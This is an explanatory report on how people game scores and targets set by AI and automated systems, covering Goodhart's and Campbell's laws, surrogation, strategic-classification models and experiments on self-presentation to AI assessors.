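# How people game the scores and targets that AI systems give them

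## What it means to game a score

AI systems and simpler automated tools now rate drivers, assess borrowers, grade essays and count steps, and a person's income, loan or school record can depend on the score. Gaming a score means raising it without advancing the purpose behind it.

A health insurer's phone app might pay a small reward to any customer who takes 10,000 steps in a day. One customer walks to work and back and reaches 10,000. Another sits on the sofa and shakes the phone, a trick researchers have tried in experiments, until it also shows 10,000. The app pays both customers the same reward.

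The goal is what the person or organisation using a score wants, which for the insurer is healthier customers. The score is the number or grade that a system computes about a person from observed data, such as the step count. The target is the level of the score that someone asks, pays or presses a person to reach, here 10,000 steps. Improvement is effort that raises the score by advancing the goal, such as walking. Gaming is effort that raises the score without advancing the goal, such as shaking the phone, whether or not it breaks a rule. The scoring rule is the formula or model that turns observed behaviour into a score. The step app's rule is addition, while a lender's may be a statistical model with dozens of variables.

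When people aim for a target, their results often cluster just past it, a pattern known as bunching. If far more customers finish the day on 10,050 steps than on 9,950, that suggests they were aiming for 10,000. The step counts don't show whether they walked the last hundred steps or shook the device to add them.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the prediction about a person but not the underlying outcome, from improvement, which changes both. Nobody can tell the two apart from the score alone, because they also need to know whether the changed behaviour causes the outcome or is only a sign of it. For health, skill or creditworthiness, that is often hard to establish.

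*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), a law article on secrecy about scoring systems, lists four conditions under which telling people about a system could lead to serious gaming. The score must be a loose enough stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. People must be able to change the characteristics it uses, which rules out age or a past criminal record. The change must be worth the money, time or trouble it takes. And it must raise the score without making them any more deserving of a good decision. The step app meets all four conditions. The manipulation cost is the money, time or trouble it takes a person to change a behaviour that the scoring rule uses. For the customer on the sofa, it is only the effort of moving a wrist. Formal models of gaming are largely built around this cost.

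Many writers use "gaming" as an accusation. Cofone and Strandburg reserve the word for socially undesirable behaviour that wins people outcomes they do not merit, and they exclude someone who works around a system's mistake to escape an unjustified refusal. Miller and colleagues point out that "good" and "bad" in this debate usually mean good and bad for whoever operates the system. This report uses a broader definition that does not imply wrongdoing, since a driver who games an unfair rating, for example, may be justified.

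### Four responses to a score

Walking and shaking are the easy cases, and much of what people do in response to scores falls between them. Schools show the range well because teachers have worked under high-stakes test scores for decades. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) classifies the ways American teachers respond when rewards and penalties depend on their students' results.

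Some of those responses are real improvements, which is what people who attach consequences to scores hope for. Teachers may give more time to instruction, work harder or find better ways to teach, and Koretz expects each, at least up to a point, to produce meaningful gains in learning.

Neglect of whatever is not scored is harder to classify. A test samples only a small part of a subject. If a teacher moves lessons away from topics that the test rarely covers and towards topics that it covers often, scores rise but overstate what students know about the subject as a whole. Koretz calls this reallocation, and notes that it can be desirable when the favoured topics matter more. The same thing can happen with the step app. A customer might give up swimming because the phone has to stay in the locker, and walk instead. The extra steps are real, but whether the customer is healthier depends on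 how much good the swimming did, so neglect can be improvement and gaming at once.

Customer ratings can also miss part of the quality they are meant to measure. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) starts from the premise that customers can rate only what they notice right away, and examines whether surveys lead employees to put friendliness ahead of technical quality, which is harder to judge. For example, a car owner can tell at once whether the mechanic was pleasant but needs longer to find out what state the brakes are in.

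Faking the data differs from neglect because it gives false data to someone who relies on it, as when the customer shakes the phone or the teacher corrects answer sheets after the exam. That is dishonest even if the target is foolish. Neglect involves no false data, since the steps are real and the exam answers are the students' own. It becomes dishonest only when the person hides it from someone who is counting on the neglected work, as when a mechanic charms the customer and conceals that he skipped the brake check.

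Koretz labels the disputed middle ground coaching, meaning preparation aimed at incidental features of a test. One test-preparation book, for example, advised students to memorise the most common whole-number solutions to the Pythagorean theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. A student who does this writes down correct answers and deceives nobody, but the score overstates the student's grasp of the theorem. Where people draw the line often depends on what they think they agreed to. In Texarkana, in the United States, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, but most observers still thought what they did was a scandal.

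The remaining response, surrogation, means coming to treat a measure as if it were the goal. This change in thinking can lead to neglect or worse, but the person sees no difference between the measure and the goal, so they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Checks designed to catch liars will therefore find the phone-shaker but miss the narrowed lessons and the sincere manager in the next example.

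### Surrogation

The term "surrogation" comes from research on management accounting. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) describes managers who lose sight of what a measure is meant to represent and then act as though the measure were the thing itself.

The usual illustration is customer satisfaction. A company wants satisfied customers but can't measure satisfaction directly, so it sends out a survey and reports the average score to its branch managers every week. A manager whose job is to raise satisfaction watches that average, explains it to superiors and celebrates when it rises. After a while the manager believes that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Staff then start asking customers to give them a 10, because anything lower counts as a failure. Harris and Tayler (2019) observe in *Don't Let Metrics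 Undermine Your Business* that customers with a complaint may respond to such a request by staying silent or giving an artificially high score, and that the pressure itself probably puts customers off. The score can therefore rise while satisfaction falls.

A cynical manager might do exactly the same things as a surrogating manager, who sees no gap between the score and the goal. The cynic knows the two have diverged and takes the bonus anyway. It is hard to tell these managers apart from outside, and impossible to do so using survey averages.

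Philosophers have a related idea called value capture. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, uses the term for cases where a simplified, external version of a person's values takes over their decisions in a given area. Nguyen describes a relative's European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends would not go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they called off dinners when they had not yet met their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. Value capture can be voluntary, and it may not show in what people say about themselves. Someone may still name health as their aim while judging each day by the step count.

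People can use a measure without being captured by it. Nguyen contrasts the captured user with one who picks step counts as a rule of thumb, checks after a few months whether their body works any better, and drops the tracker if it doesn't. Capture can also happen without a reward. Governments became intent on climbing the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, although no concrete reward was attached.

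### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two sayings from the 1970s dominate discussion of this subject, and writers often treat them as one.

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks, including Britain's, began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a conference in Sydney that year, saying that a statistical pattern tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

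The best-known version of Goodhart's law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is catchier and stronger than the original, which described only a tendency. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that wider interpretation may have left the term ambiguous. Here it means that a measure loses its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The law doesn't specify how much value the measure loses or how fast.

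Campbell's law comes from the evaluation of social programmes. The American psychologist Donald Campbell set it out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011). According to the law, the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it is meant to monitor.

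The main difference between the two laws is that Goodhart's law is about a number that stops being informative, while Campbell's law adds that the activity behind the number can suffer too. Campbell's police example shows both. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, or by recording them only once solved, which made the statistic inaccurate. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to a list of other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed. Those deals undermined justice as well as the statistic. In the step app example, shaking the phone does little beyond making the insurer's data inaccurate, but a customer who gives up better exercise to collect steps may end up less fit.

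Goodhart adds in his later account that the authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may ignore manipulation of the figures when they notice it. A school or company that reports its scores to someone higher up has the same incentive.

### Where people meet scores

Gig platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps combine customers' star ratings with records of how many jobs a worker accepts, cancels and completes. Workers with a good record can get more or better-paid jobs, while those with a poor one can lose access to the app. This is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign and monitor work and to rate and discipline workers.

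A credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, usually from past payments and existing debts, though some lenders also use data from a borrower's phone. It affects whether the person gets a loan, how large the loan is and what interest rate they pay.

In schools, the score may be an exam mark, a grade from essay-grading software or a progress bar in a tutoring program. These scores affect students' grades and admissions. Teachers also have a stake where governments reward or punish schools by their results.

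Fitness trackers measure movement in steps, minutes or calories. The result often affects only whether the wearer earns a badge and feels satisfied, but some employers and insurers tie financial incentives to it.

### Who or what does the scoring

The evidence on gaming comes from a mix of three arrangements that differ in who sets the target and what computes the score. An AI system is the judge in only one of them.

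An AI assessor judges a person's work or character in place of a human judge, such as a language model that marks essays or a system that evaluates recorded job interviews. People who face an AI assessor can change what they do or how they come across, including their wording, their tone and the traits they choose to display. They usually have to guess what the system favours. Cofone and Strandburg note that when a system maps many inputs to an output in a complex way, it is unclear which combination of changes would help, if any. People then act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong.

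In the second arrangement, a statistical model computes a score from recorded facts, as in most lending. Such models are older, and there is far more evidence about them. Because the inputs are on record and the lender eventually learns who repaid, researchers can check whether higher scores went with better outcomes. Credit is therefore a good place to study how the effort, expense and rewards of manipulation shape behaviour, and whether a strategy-robust rule helps. Such a scoring rule is trained to allow for how people will change their behaviour in response to it. The same basic problem arises with AI assessors, but credit data cannot show how people try to impress one that reads or listens.

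Finally, a manager may set a quota and leave the counting to software. A warehouse might require a certain number of items per hour, with a scanner that keeps the tally and a program that sends warnings. The software does not judge quality or character, and a supervisor with a clipboard could produce much of the same behaviour. Quota studies can still show how people respond to pressure when they can barely reach a target, their job depends on it and the counting never stops. People would probably respond in some of the same ways to an AI assessor with the same power over their jobs, but a quota study cannot show which responses depend on the judge being an AI.

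Real workplaces combine these arrangements. Passengers rate a ride-hailing driver, software averages their ratings, the company decides which average is too low, and a model may use the average to assign trips. A driver who hands out bottled water to protect that average is trying to influence the passengers, even though software will act on the number.

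## Models of why people game scores

Economists have long puzzled over why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for measured results. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) seek the answer in jobs made up of several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for results makes people work harder, but it also shifts their attention from unmeasured tasks to measured ones.

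One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is an American dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents expected this to make teachers neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and argued that a flat salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out conditions under which the opponents are right.

They make the argument with a home renovation. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. Builders take some satisfaction in their work, so the builder will put in a certain amount of effort for a flat fee and divide it however the homeowner likes. An hour spent on speed is exactly as tiring as an hour spent on care. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on care reduces the bonus, so the builder puts all the effort into speed. A job done with no care is worthless, so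 the best bonus is zero, even though the homeowner can measure punctuality and the builder would respond to the money.

That result is extreme because the two tasks compete for every hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the worker does some of both tasks and risk plays no part, the best reward for a unit of measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of measured and unmeasured work is worth to the employer. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured work becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder it becomes as the worker does more measured work. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the employer should pay the full value of the measured work. If each task makes the other harder, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should pay less. If each makes the other easier, as when students who have mastered arithmetic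 are easier to teach to reason, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more than the measured work is worth by itself.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as a case that fits the theory. McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned stores typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A salaried manager with a sales bonus would not lose money later for letting the store run down, as a franchisee would, so the company has reason to keep the bonus small. Other differences between franchisees and managers could also explain the pattern.

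### A worked example

Suppose the insurer now pays for every extra thousand steps its app records, instead of for reaching 10,000. A customer can walk e thousand extra steps, shake the phone to add g thousand, or do some of each. The app records e + g thousand extra steps, but only the e thousand walked make the customer healthier.

The insurer pays b dollars per thousand steps. Walking costs the customer c₁e²/2 in time and trouble, and shaking costs c₂g²/2. The squares mean that each extra step is more trouble than the one before. Set c₁ at 2 and c₂ at 0.5, so that shaking is a quarter of the trouble of walking the same number of steps. The customer wants to maximise

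b(e + g) − c₁e²/2 − c₂g²/2

A little more walking earns b and takes effort worth c₁e, so the customer walks until the two are equal, at e = b/c₁. In the same way, the customer shakes the phone until g = b/c₂. With a reward of $1, the customer walks 500 extra steps and shakes the phone for another 2,000. In thousands of steps, the score rises by 2.5 and the goal by 0.5. The customer both improves and games the score on the same day because a little of either takes little effort.

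Doubling the reward doubles both the real and the fake steps. The customer now walks 1,000 steps and records another 4,000 by shaking, so a fifth of the recorded steps are still real. The insurer's bill rises from $2.50 to $10, because it pays twice as much per step for twice as many steps. Each thousand real steps now costs it $10 instead of $5.

So far the reward has done some good, but that can change if time spent gaming replaces real exercise that the app doesn't record. Suppose that for every thousand steps the customer shakes, they skip some swimming that would have done them as much good as 500 steps. The customer earns nothing for swimming and, in this example, doesn't mind skipping it, so they walk and shake as much as before. The last two columns of the table show the effect on the goal, measured in steps.

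| Reward per 1,000 steps | Walked | Shaken | Rise in score | Change in goal if no swimming is lost | Change in goal if swimming is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | +500 | −500 |
| $2 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | +1,000 | −1,000 |

When the customer swims less, the reward makes them less healthy, and a bigger reward does more harm. The harm begins when the customer loses more than 250 steps' worth of swimming per thousand steps shaken, a ratio equal to c₂ divided by c₁. The insurer can't tell from its data which column applies, because the score is the same in both.

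Suppose no swimming is lost and a thousand real steps are worth $5 to the insurer. An insurer that took the score at face value would pay up to $5 per thousand recorded steps. But if the customer's trouble counts as a cost, and the reward only moves money from the insurer to the customer, the best reward is $1, which is $5 multiplied by the fifth of the score that is real. At $2, the customer's trouble cancels out the whole benefit. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows more generally that pay based on something other than the employer's real objective will not usually produce the ideal effort, even from workers who don't mind risk. How well the best contract works depends on how the measure and the objective are related.

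The insurer could also use a better sensor to make shaking harder. If shaking became as much trouble as walking, so that c₂ rose to 2, the customer would shake only 500 steps and half the recorded steps would be real. The recorded total would fall from 2,500 to 1,000, although the customer walked just as far as before. A manager who watched only the average score might conclude that the new sensor had ruined the scheme.

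### Strategic classification

Lenders and schools often make a yes-or-no decision instead of paying for each point scored. Computer scientists call the study of how people respond to such decisions strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that children from homes with more books tend to do better at school. A school could choose students by the number of books in their homes, but parents who knew this could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

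Their model is a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Each person starts with some features x, such as 80 books at home, and a true label h(x), which is +1 if Jury ought to accept them and −1 if not. The game then has two moves:

1. Jury publishes a rule f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) anyone on the basis of their features.
2. Contestant sees the rule and can change the features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant picks the y that makes f(y) − c(x, y) as large as possible.

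Jury wants its decisions to match the true labels people had before they changed their features. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so Contestant will change features only if that costs less than 2. Because Jury moves first and knows the costs, it can work out how people will respond to any rule and choose the one that will be most accurate after they respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.

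Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books. A place is worth $500 to a family and books cost $10 each, so a family will buy up to 50 books to get in. If the school sets the cut-off at 100, families with 50 books can get in. If it sets the cut-off at 150, families who started with 100 can just reach it and families who started with fewer can't. The school then picks the right children, but many of their parents have to buy books they don't want.

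The school in this example knows everything about the families. Hardt and colleagues also consider a Jury that knows the costs but has to learn the true labels from a sample. They give an algorithm that gets as close as Jury likes to the best possible accuracy, provided that the costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of a change is the price of where a person ends up minus the value of where they started, as it is with books. The algorithm runs quickly even on some problems that are too hard for ordinary machine learning, because the changes people make smooth out the difficult details. For costs in general, they prove that no fast algorithm can reliably get close to the best rule unless P = NP.

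They also tried the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated the cost to spammers of changing their messages. Removing a link to malware, for example, is costly because it defeats the message's purpose. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the estimated costs were quite inaccurate and there was only a little gaming. However, they simulated the spammers' responses from the model, so the test shows that the method tolerates errors in the costs, but not that real spammers behave this way.

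### When a rule can bring improvement

In Hardt and colleagues' game, Jury tries to discount every change people make, so a family that bought 50 books and read them all would count the same as one that left them in the attic. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask instead when a rule can lead people to put their effort into something useful.

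In their example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. Students can study, which helps with both, or they can cheat on the test and copy the homework. Say an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, students will cheat. If the two count equally, an hour of studying brings 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying brings 3, so students will study even if the teacher never catches anyone cheating.

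This doesn't work if cheating is too easy. Suppose an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points. A student could then replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left over. No way of weighting the two marks would make that student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some rule will bring about the useful effort whenever people can't replace it with less effort of other kinds that does at least as well on every measure. A weighted sum of the measures is then enough.

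They apply the same idea to restaurant listings. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both reviews and visitors. A platform that counts both therefore gives the owner more reason to improve the food.

The teacher in this example knows that studying produces learning and that copying doesn't. Evaluators often lack that kind of knowledge. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, programs that anyone can help write. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company's rule will improve its applicants. If good programmers simply tend to contribute more, the rule will increase contributions but not skill. Past data on applicants could look the same in both cases.

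Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the average true outcome after people respond to a rule minus the average before. They prove that reliably finding rules that bring improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which, because any method that does the first could also be used to do the second. A rule based entirely on a feature that is only a sign of the goal can still bring improvement if the easiest way to change the sign is to change its cause, so dropping every such feature isn't enough to find the rules that work. For example, a blood test for fitness could bring improvement if exercising were easier than tampering with the sample.

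An evaluator may be able to learn what causes an outcome by watching how people respond to its scoring. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university whose records show that successful students had good school grades and also had parents who drove expensive cars to the open day. If the university gives weight to cars, families will rent them. Cars will then stop predicting success, and the university will give them less weight when it next updates its formula. If the university gives weight to grades, applicants will study more and do better at university, which confirms that grades matter. In the model, repeating this enough times shows the evaluator which features affect the outcome.

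The university has to admit some of the wrong students along the way and see how they turn out. The model also assumes that changing one feature doesn't change the others, and that people make real changes instead of falsifying their records, since the university couldn't learn from forged grades whether studying helps.

#### Choosing between gaming and improvement

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models each person as choosing whether to game the score, improve or do nothing. Improving takes more effort than gaming but tends to raise the score further, though neither is certain to raise it enough.

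For example, suppose acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant. Gaming lowers the applicant's net benefit by 0.1 and adds either 5 or 15 points, with equal chances. Improvement lowers it by 0.4 and adds either 20 or 30 points, also with equal chances. An applicant who is 4 points short will game, because both options are sure to work and gaming lowers the net benefit less. At 12 points short, gaming has only an even chance of working and improvement is certain to work, so improvement is the better choice. At 25 points short, gaming can't work and improvement is barely worth trying. At 35 points short, neither option can work, so the applicant does nothing.

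If the firm raises its cut-off by 8 points, the applicant who was 4 points short is now 12 short and switches from gaming to improvement. The firm in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model can therefore encourage improvement by being stricter, even if it cares only about its own profit. But the applicant who was 25 points short is now 33 short and gives up, so a stricter rule can also discourage people who would have improved.

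They find that fairness rules can have a similar side effect. A firm that evens out acceptance rates between groups without anticipating how people will respond may weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. In the example above, lowering the cut-off would do this by making gaming feasible again. A firm that anticipates the responses can meet the same fairness rule and keep the incentive. These results come from theory and from simulations based on American credit-score statistics, and they rest on the generous assumption that anyone who chooses improvement ends up qualified.

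### Who pays for a stricter rule

The school that raised its cut-off from 100 books to 150 chose the right children, but some families who already had enough books had to buy more. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of cost the social burden and defines it as the least that people who deserve acceptance must spend, on average, to get it.

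Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, an institution can't avoid a trade-off between accuracy and the burden on people who deserve to get in. Once people start gaming, the institution can become more accurate only by raising its cut-off above the one that would be most accurate without gaming, and this always increases the burden. They suggest that institutions should often settle for a compromise between the two. After a natural disaster, for instance, an aid organisation has to guard against false claims because its money is limited, but the people who most need help may also find it hardest to provide the proof it asks for.

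The burden can also fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues looked at 301,536 American credit scores and whether each borrower later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. Among people who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. A lender that raises its cut-off to guard against gaming would therefore make creditworthy Black borrowers raise their scores more, on average, than creditworthy white borrowers. The difference in scores comes from real data, but Milli and colleagues assumed how much money or effort it takes to gain a point, so they couldn't measure the size of the extra burden.

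Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, model what happens when responding is harder for one group than another. In the school example, suppose some families live near a bookshop and pay $10 a book, while others pay $20. The first group will buy up to 50 books and the second up to 25. To pick out the families who started with at least 100, the school would need a cut-off of 150 for the first group and 125 for the second, but it must use one cut-off for everybody. At 140, it lets in families near the bookshop who started with only 90 books and turns away families further off who started with 114. Hu and colleagues prove that whenever an institution makes mistakes, they follow this pattern: it wrongly accepts people from the group that can respond more easily and wrongly rejects people from the other.

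Helping the second group to pay can leave families in both groups worse off. Suppose the school has set the cut-off at 125 because it hates to turn away a deserving child. It then offers to pay half the price of books for the families who live further away. Everyone now pays $10 a book, so the school can raise its cut-off to 150 and sort both groups correctly. A family in the second group with 120 books used to spend $100 to get in and now spends $300, even with the subsidy. A family near the bookshop with 100 books used to spend $250 and now spends $500. Only the school is better off. Hu and colleagues show that such cases exist, not that subsidies usually have this result. In other cases a subsidy makes the school's mistakes less lopsided.

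### Giving less weight to what is easy to fake

An institution that uses data to set a price or a credit limit, not just to say yes or no, can also change how much weight it gives each piece of data. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows why the institution may do best to use less of the information in the data than it could.

In their model, the institution observes

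x = η + mβγ

Here η, which the institution wants to know, is what the person's data would look like if nothing depended on the data. The rest is gaming, which grows with the weight β that the institution gives the data, the person's talent for gaming γ, and m, which reflects how easy the data are to manipulate. Likewise, the customer using the step app shakes the phone more when each step earns more.

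Some people are better at gaming than others, so the institution can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from everyone's x. A high x might mean a good borrower or a skilful gamer, and the more weight the institution gives to x, the harder it becomes to tell them apart.

Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which η and γ vary equally and are unrelated, with m equal to 1. An institution that ignores gaming would give the data a weight of 1. Once people responded, it would find the data less reliable and reduce the weight. People would then game less, and the adjustments would continue until the weight settled at 0.68. The best weight is lower, at 0.59. The average squared error, by their formula, is 1.00 at a weight of 1, which is no better than ignoring the data. It falls to 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and to 0.29 at 0.59. Most of the gain in this case therefore comes from updating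 the rule after people respond. In other cases, especially when the best gamers are the people with the lowest η, deliberately setting the weight below the level where it settles can matter much more.

Going slightly below 0.68 helps because it reduces gaming, which makes the data more accurate. It also does little harm, because at 0.68 the institution is already making the best use of the data it has, and using them slightly less well makes almost no difference.

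Sticking to the lower weight takes discipline, because when the institution uses 0.59, the weight that best fits its newest data is 0.74. If it switched to 0.74, people would game more and the data would get worse again. Competition makes holding back harder, because a bank that uses credit data less than its rivals do will lose out to them, even if all of them would make better decisions by holding back together. Frankel and Kartik suggest this could be a reason for governments to step in.

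This advice assumes that skill at gaming a score has no value of its own. An admissions office, for example, may value applicants' ability to prepare for a test because the same ability could help them in later courses. If the office values it enough, the advice can reverse, and the test deserves more weight.

### What the models assume

In most of these models, the institution knows how hard it is for people to make each kind of change. The school, for example, knew what books cost and what a place was worth. A real lender would have to measure how hard it is for borrowers to change the behaviour its rule uses. Without such measurements, the models can show the direction in which a rule change will shift people's behaviour, but not the size of the shift. Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately simplified and its main point as qualitative.

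The models also tend to assume that people understand the rule and respond to it perfectly. Milli and colleagues doubt that anyone does this when a rule is new. They expect people to learn over time, as self-published romance authors did by swapping tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Institutions could respond by raising their cut-offs gradually. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who don't fully understand the rule or what affects what.

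People usually have to guess what AI assessors favour. Models of gaming can predict what a job applicant will do given a certain guess, but someone has to ask or observe applicants to learn what they guess.

These models do not cover surrogation, because everyone in them knows the difference between the score and the goal and chooses how much effort to put into each.

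## Experiments on people who know an AI is judging them

Many people who hear that an AI will assess them assume that it values logic over intuition, so they describe themselves as more logical and less intuitive. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse tested this in twelve studies with 13,342 participants in *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025). They told some participants that an AI or algorithm would assess them and others that a human would, then compared how the two groups presented themselves. More applicants now know when an AI is assessing them, partly because some laws require employers to tell them.

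An early hint came from a survey of 1,421 job applicants who had taken game-based tests from Equalture, an employment software company. Equalture had not told them who or what would judge the results. Most suspected an algorithm, and the more strongly they suspected it, the more they reported adjusting their behaviour. But the correlation was only 0.12, and it may have arisen because anxious applicants were more likely to do both.

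### Seeming analytical

Goergen and colleagues then advertised two event-planning jobs on Upwork, a website for freelancers. The advertisements differed only in whether they promised assessment by an AI or by a human. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 278 applicants' ratings averaged 4.41 under AI assessment and 4.02 under human assessment.

This pilot had a real job at stake, but it was the least controlled of the experiments. The researchers invited freelancers in alternating batches and could not guarantee that assignment was random. If the assessor made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. The form also asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which encouraged them to promote themselves.

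Study 1 solved the assignment problem through randomization, but it did not involve a real job. The researchers asked 513 people to imagine applying to a fictitious college and told them that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a seven-point scale. Agreement with analytical statements averaged 6.00 under AI assessment and 5.59 under human assessment, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Agreement with intuitive statements was lower under AI assessment by about as much.

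Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they thought their assessor would favour analytical traits. They gave the AI 5.79 and the human 4.19. Those who expected more emphasis on analysis tended to describe themselves as more analytical.

Another study of 1,166 people, chosen to match the American population in age, gender and ethnicity, found a smaller effect of 0.30. The effect was stronger among younger people. Knowing more about AI, or using it more often, made no detectable difference.

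People also try to impress human judges, so Goergen and colleagues tested how much of the adjustment was specific to AI. In Study 3 they surveyed people twice, at least four days apart, and 1,138 completed both rounds. In the first round, participants who described how they approached tasks without any mention of assessment averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People therefore shifted their answers for both assessors, but more than twice as far for the AI. Participants who faced a different assessor in each round averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human.

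The researchers calculated that if an employer wanted people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns. However, the calculation used people's descriptions of themselves, and no AI or employer chose anyone. Some of the 27% would probably have crossed the cut-off even without an AI assessor, because people rarely answer the same questions identically twice.

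Participants in Study 3 also described themselves to the AI as less creative, less willing to take risks and less attentive to ethical and social considerations. They said they put in less effort too, which is hard to explain as an attempt to impress anyone, so some changes under AI assessment may not be strategic.

### Changing what people believe about the AI

If people seem more analytical because they think an AI rewards it, changing that belief should change how they present themselves. Goergen and colleagues tested this by having people apply to join a pool of research participants. Applicants ranked four analytical and four intuitive traits by how well each described them. The rankings affected whether they got in, so applicants had a small but real stake in their answers.

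The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to between 10, if all four come first, and 26, if all four come last. A lower total means a more analytical self-description. In the first experiment with this task, the median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to judge them and 18 for people who expected a person to. That difference is equivalent to moving one analytical trait up two places, past two intuitive ones.

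Two further experiments added a group that expected an algorithm to judge them but first had to question their assumptions about it. In one, they wrote down reasons why they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at. In the other, they read that it was wrong to think an algorithm could not process emotions and intuition, and wrote down a reason why an algorithm might consider these.

| Experiment | Participants | Human assessor | AI assessor | AI assessor, after the writing task |
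|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking task only | 1,789 | 18 | 16 | not tested |
| Reasons their expectations might be wrong | 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| A reason AI might consider emotion | 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21 |

The general exercise removed the effect, and the specific one reversed it. People who had just written about an algorithm's grasp of emotion presented themselves as slightly more intuitive than people who expected a human to judge them. This is good evidence that beliefs drive the behaviour. It also suggests that correcting a belief may not make people more candid, since they may just change how they present themselves to suit the new belief.

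Uneven dropout weakens the evidence somewhat. In the first of the two belief experiments, 196 people left the group with the writing task, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups. In the second, 144 left, compared with 31 and 34. People who abandon a survey when it asks them to write may differ from those who stay, so the groups were no longer fully comparable.

### Writing captions for ChatGPT

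Describing yourself is quick, and exaggerating takes almost no effort. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) studied people who had to produce something instead. They paid 208 people in the United States to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They told 105 of them that ChatGPT would grade the captions and 103 that a graduate student would.

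Both kinds of grader had the same instructions, which were to give each caption up to three points each for interest, effort and accuracy. Participants knew these criteria but not how a grader would apply them. They earned $8 for taking part, plus $1 for every caption that their grader ranked in the top 30% for that picture. Since the same share of captions won a bonus under either grader, a participant who expected ChatGPT to be lenient had no reason to put in less effort.

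People wrote longer captions for ChatGPT than for the graduate student, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, and spent less time on each, 85 seconds instead of 94. They pasted text into 20.1% of their captions for ChatGPT and 10.4% of those for the student. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign that someone used an outside tool, such as ChatGPT, so they estimate that tool use rose by 9.7 percentage points.

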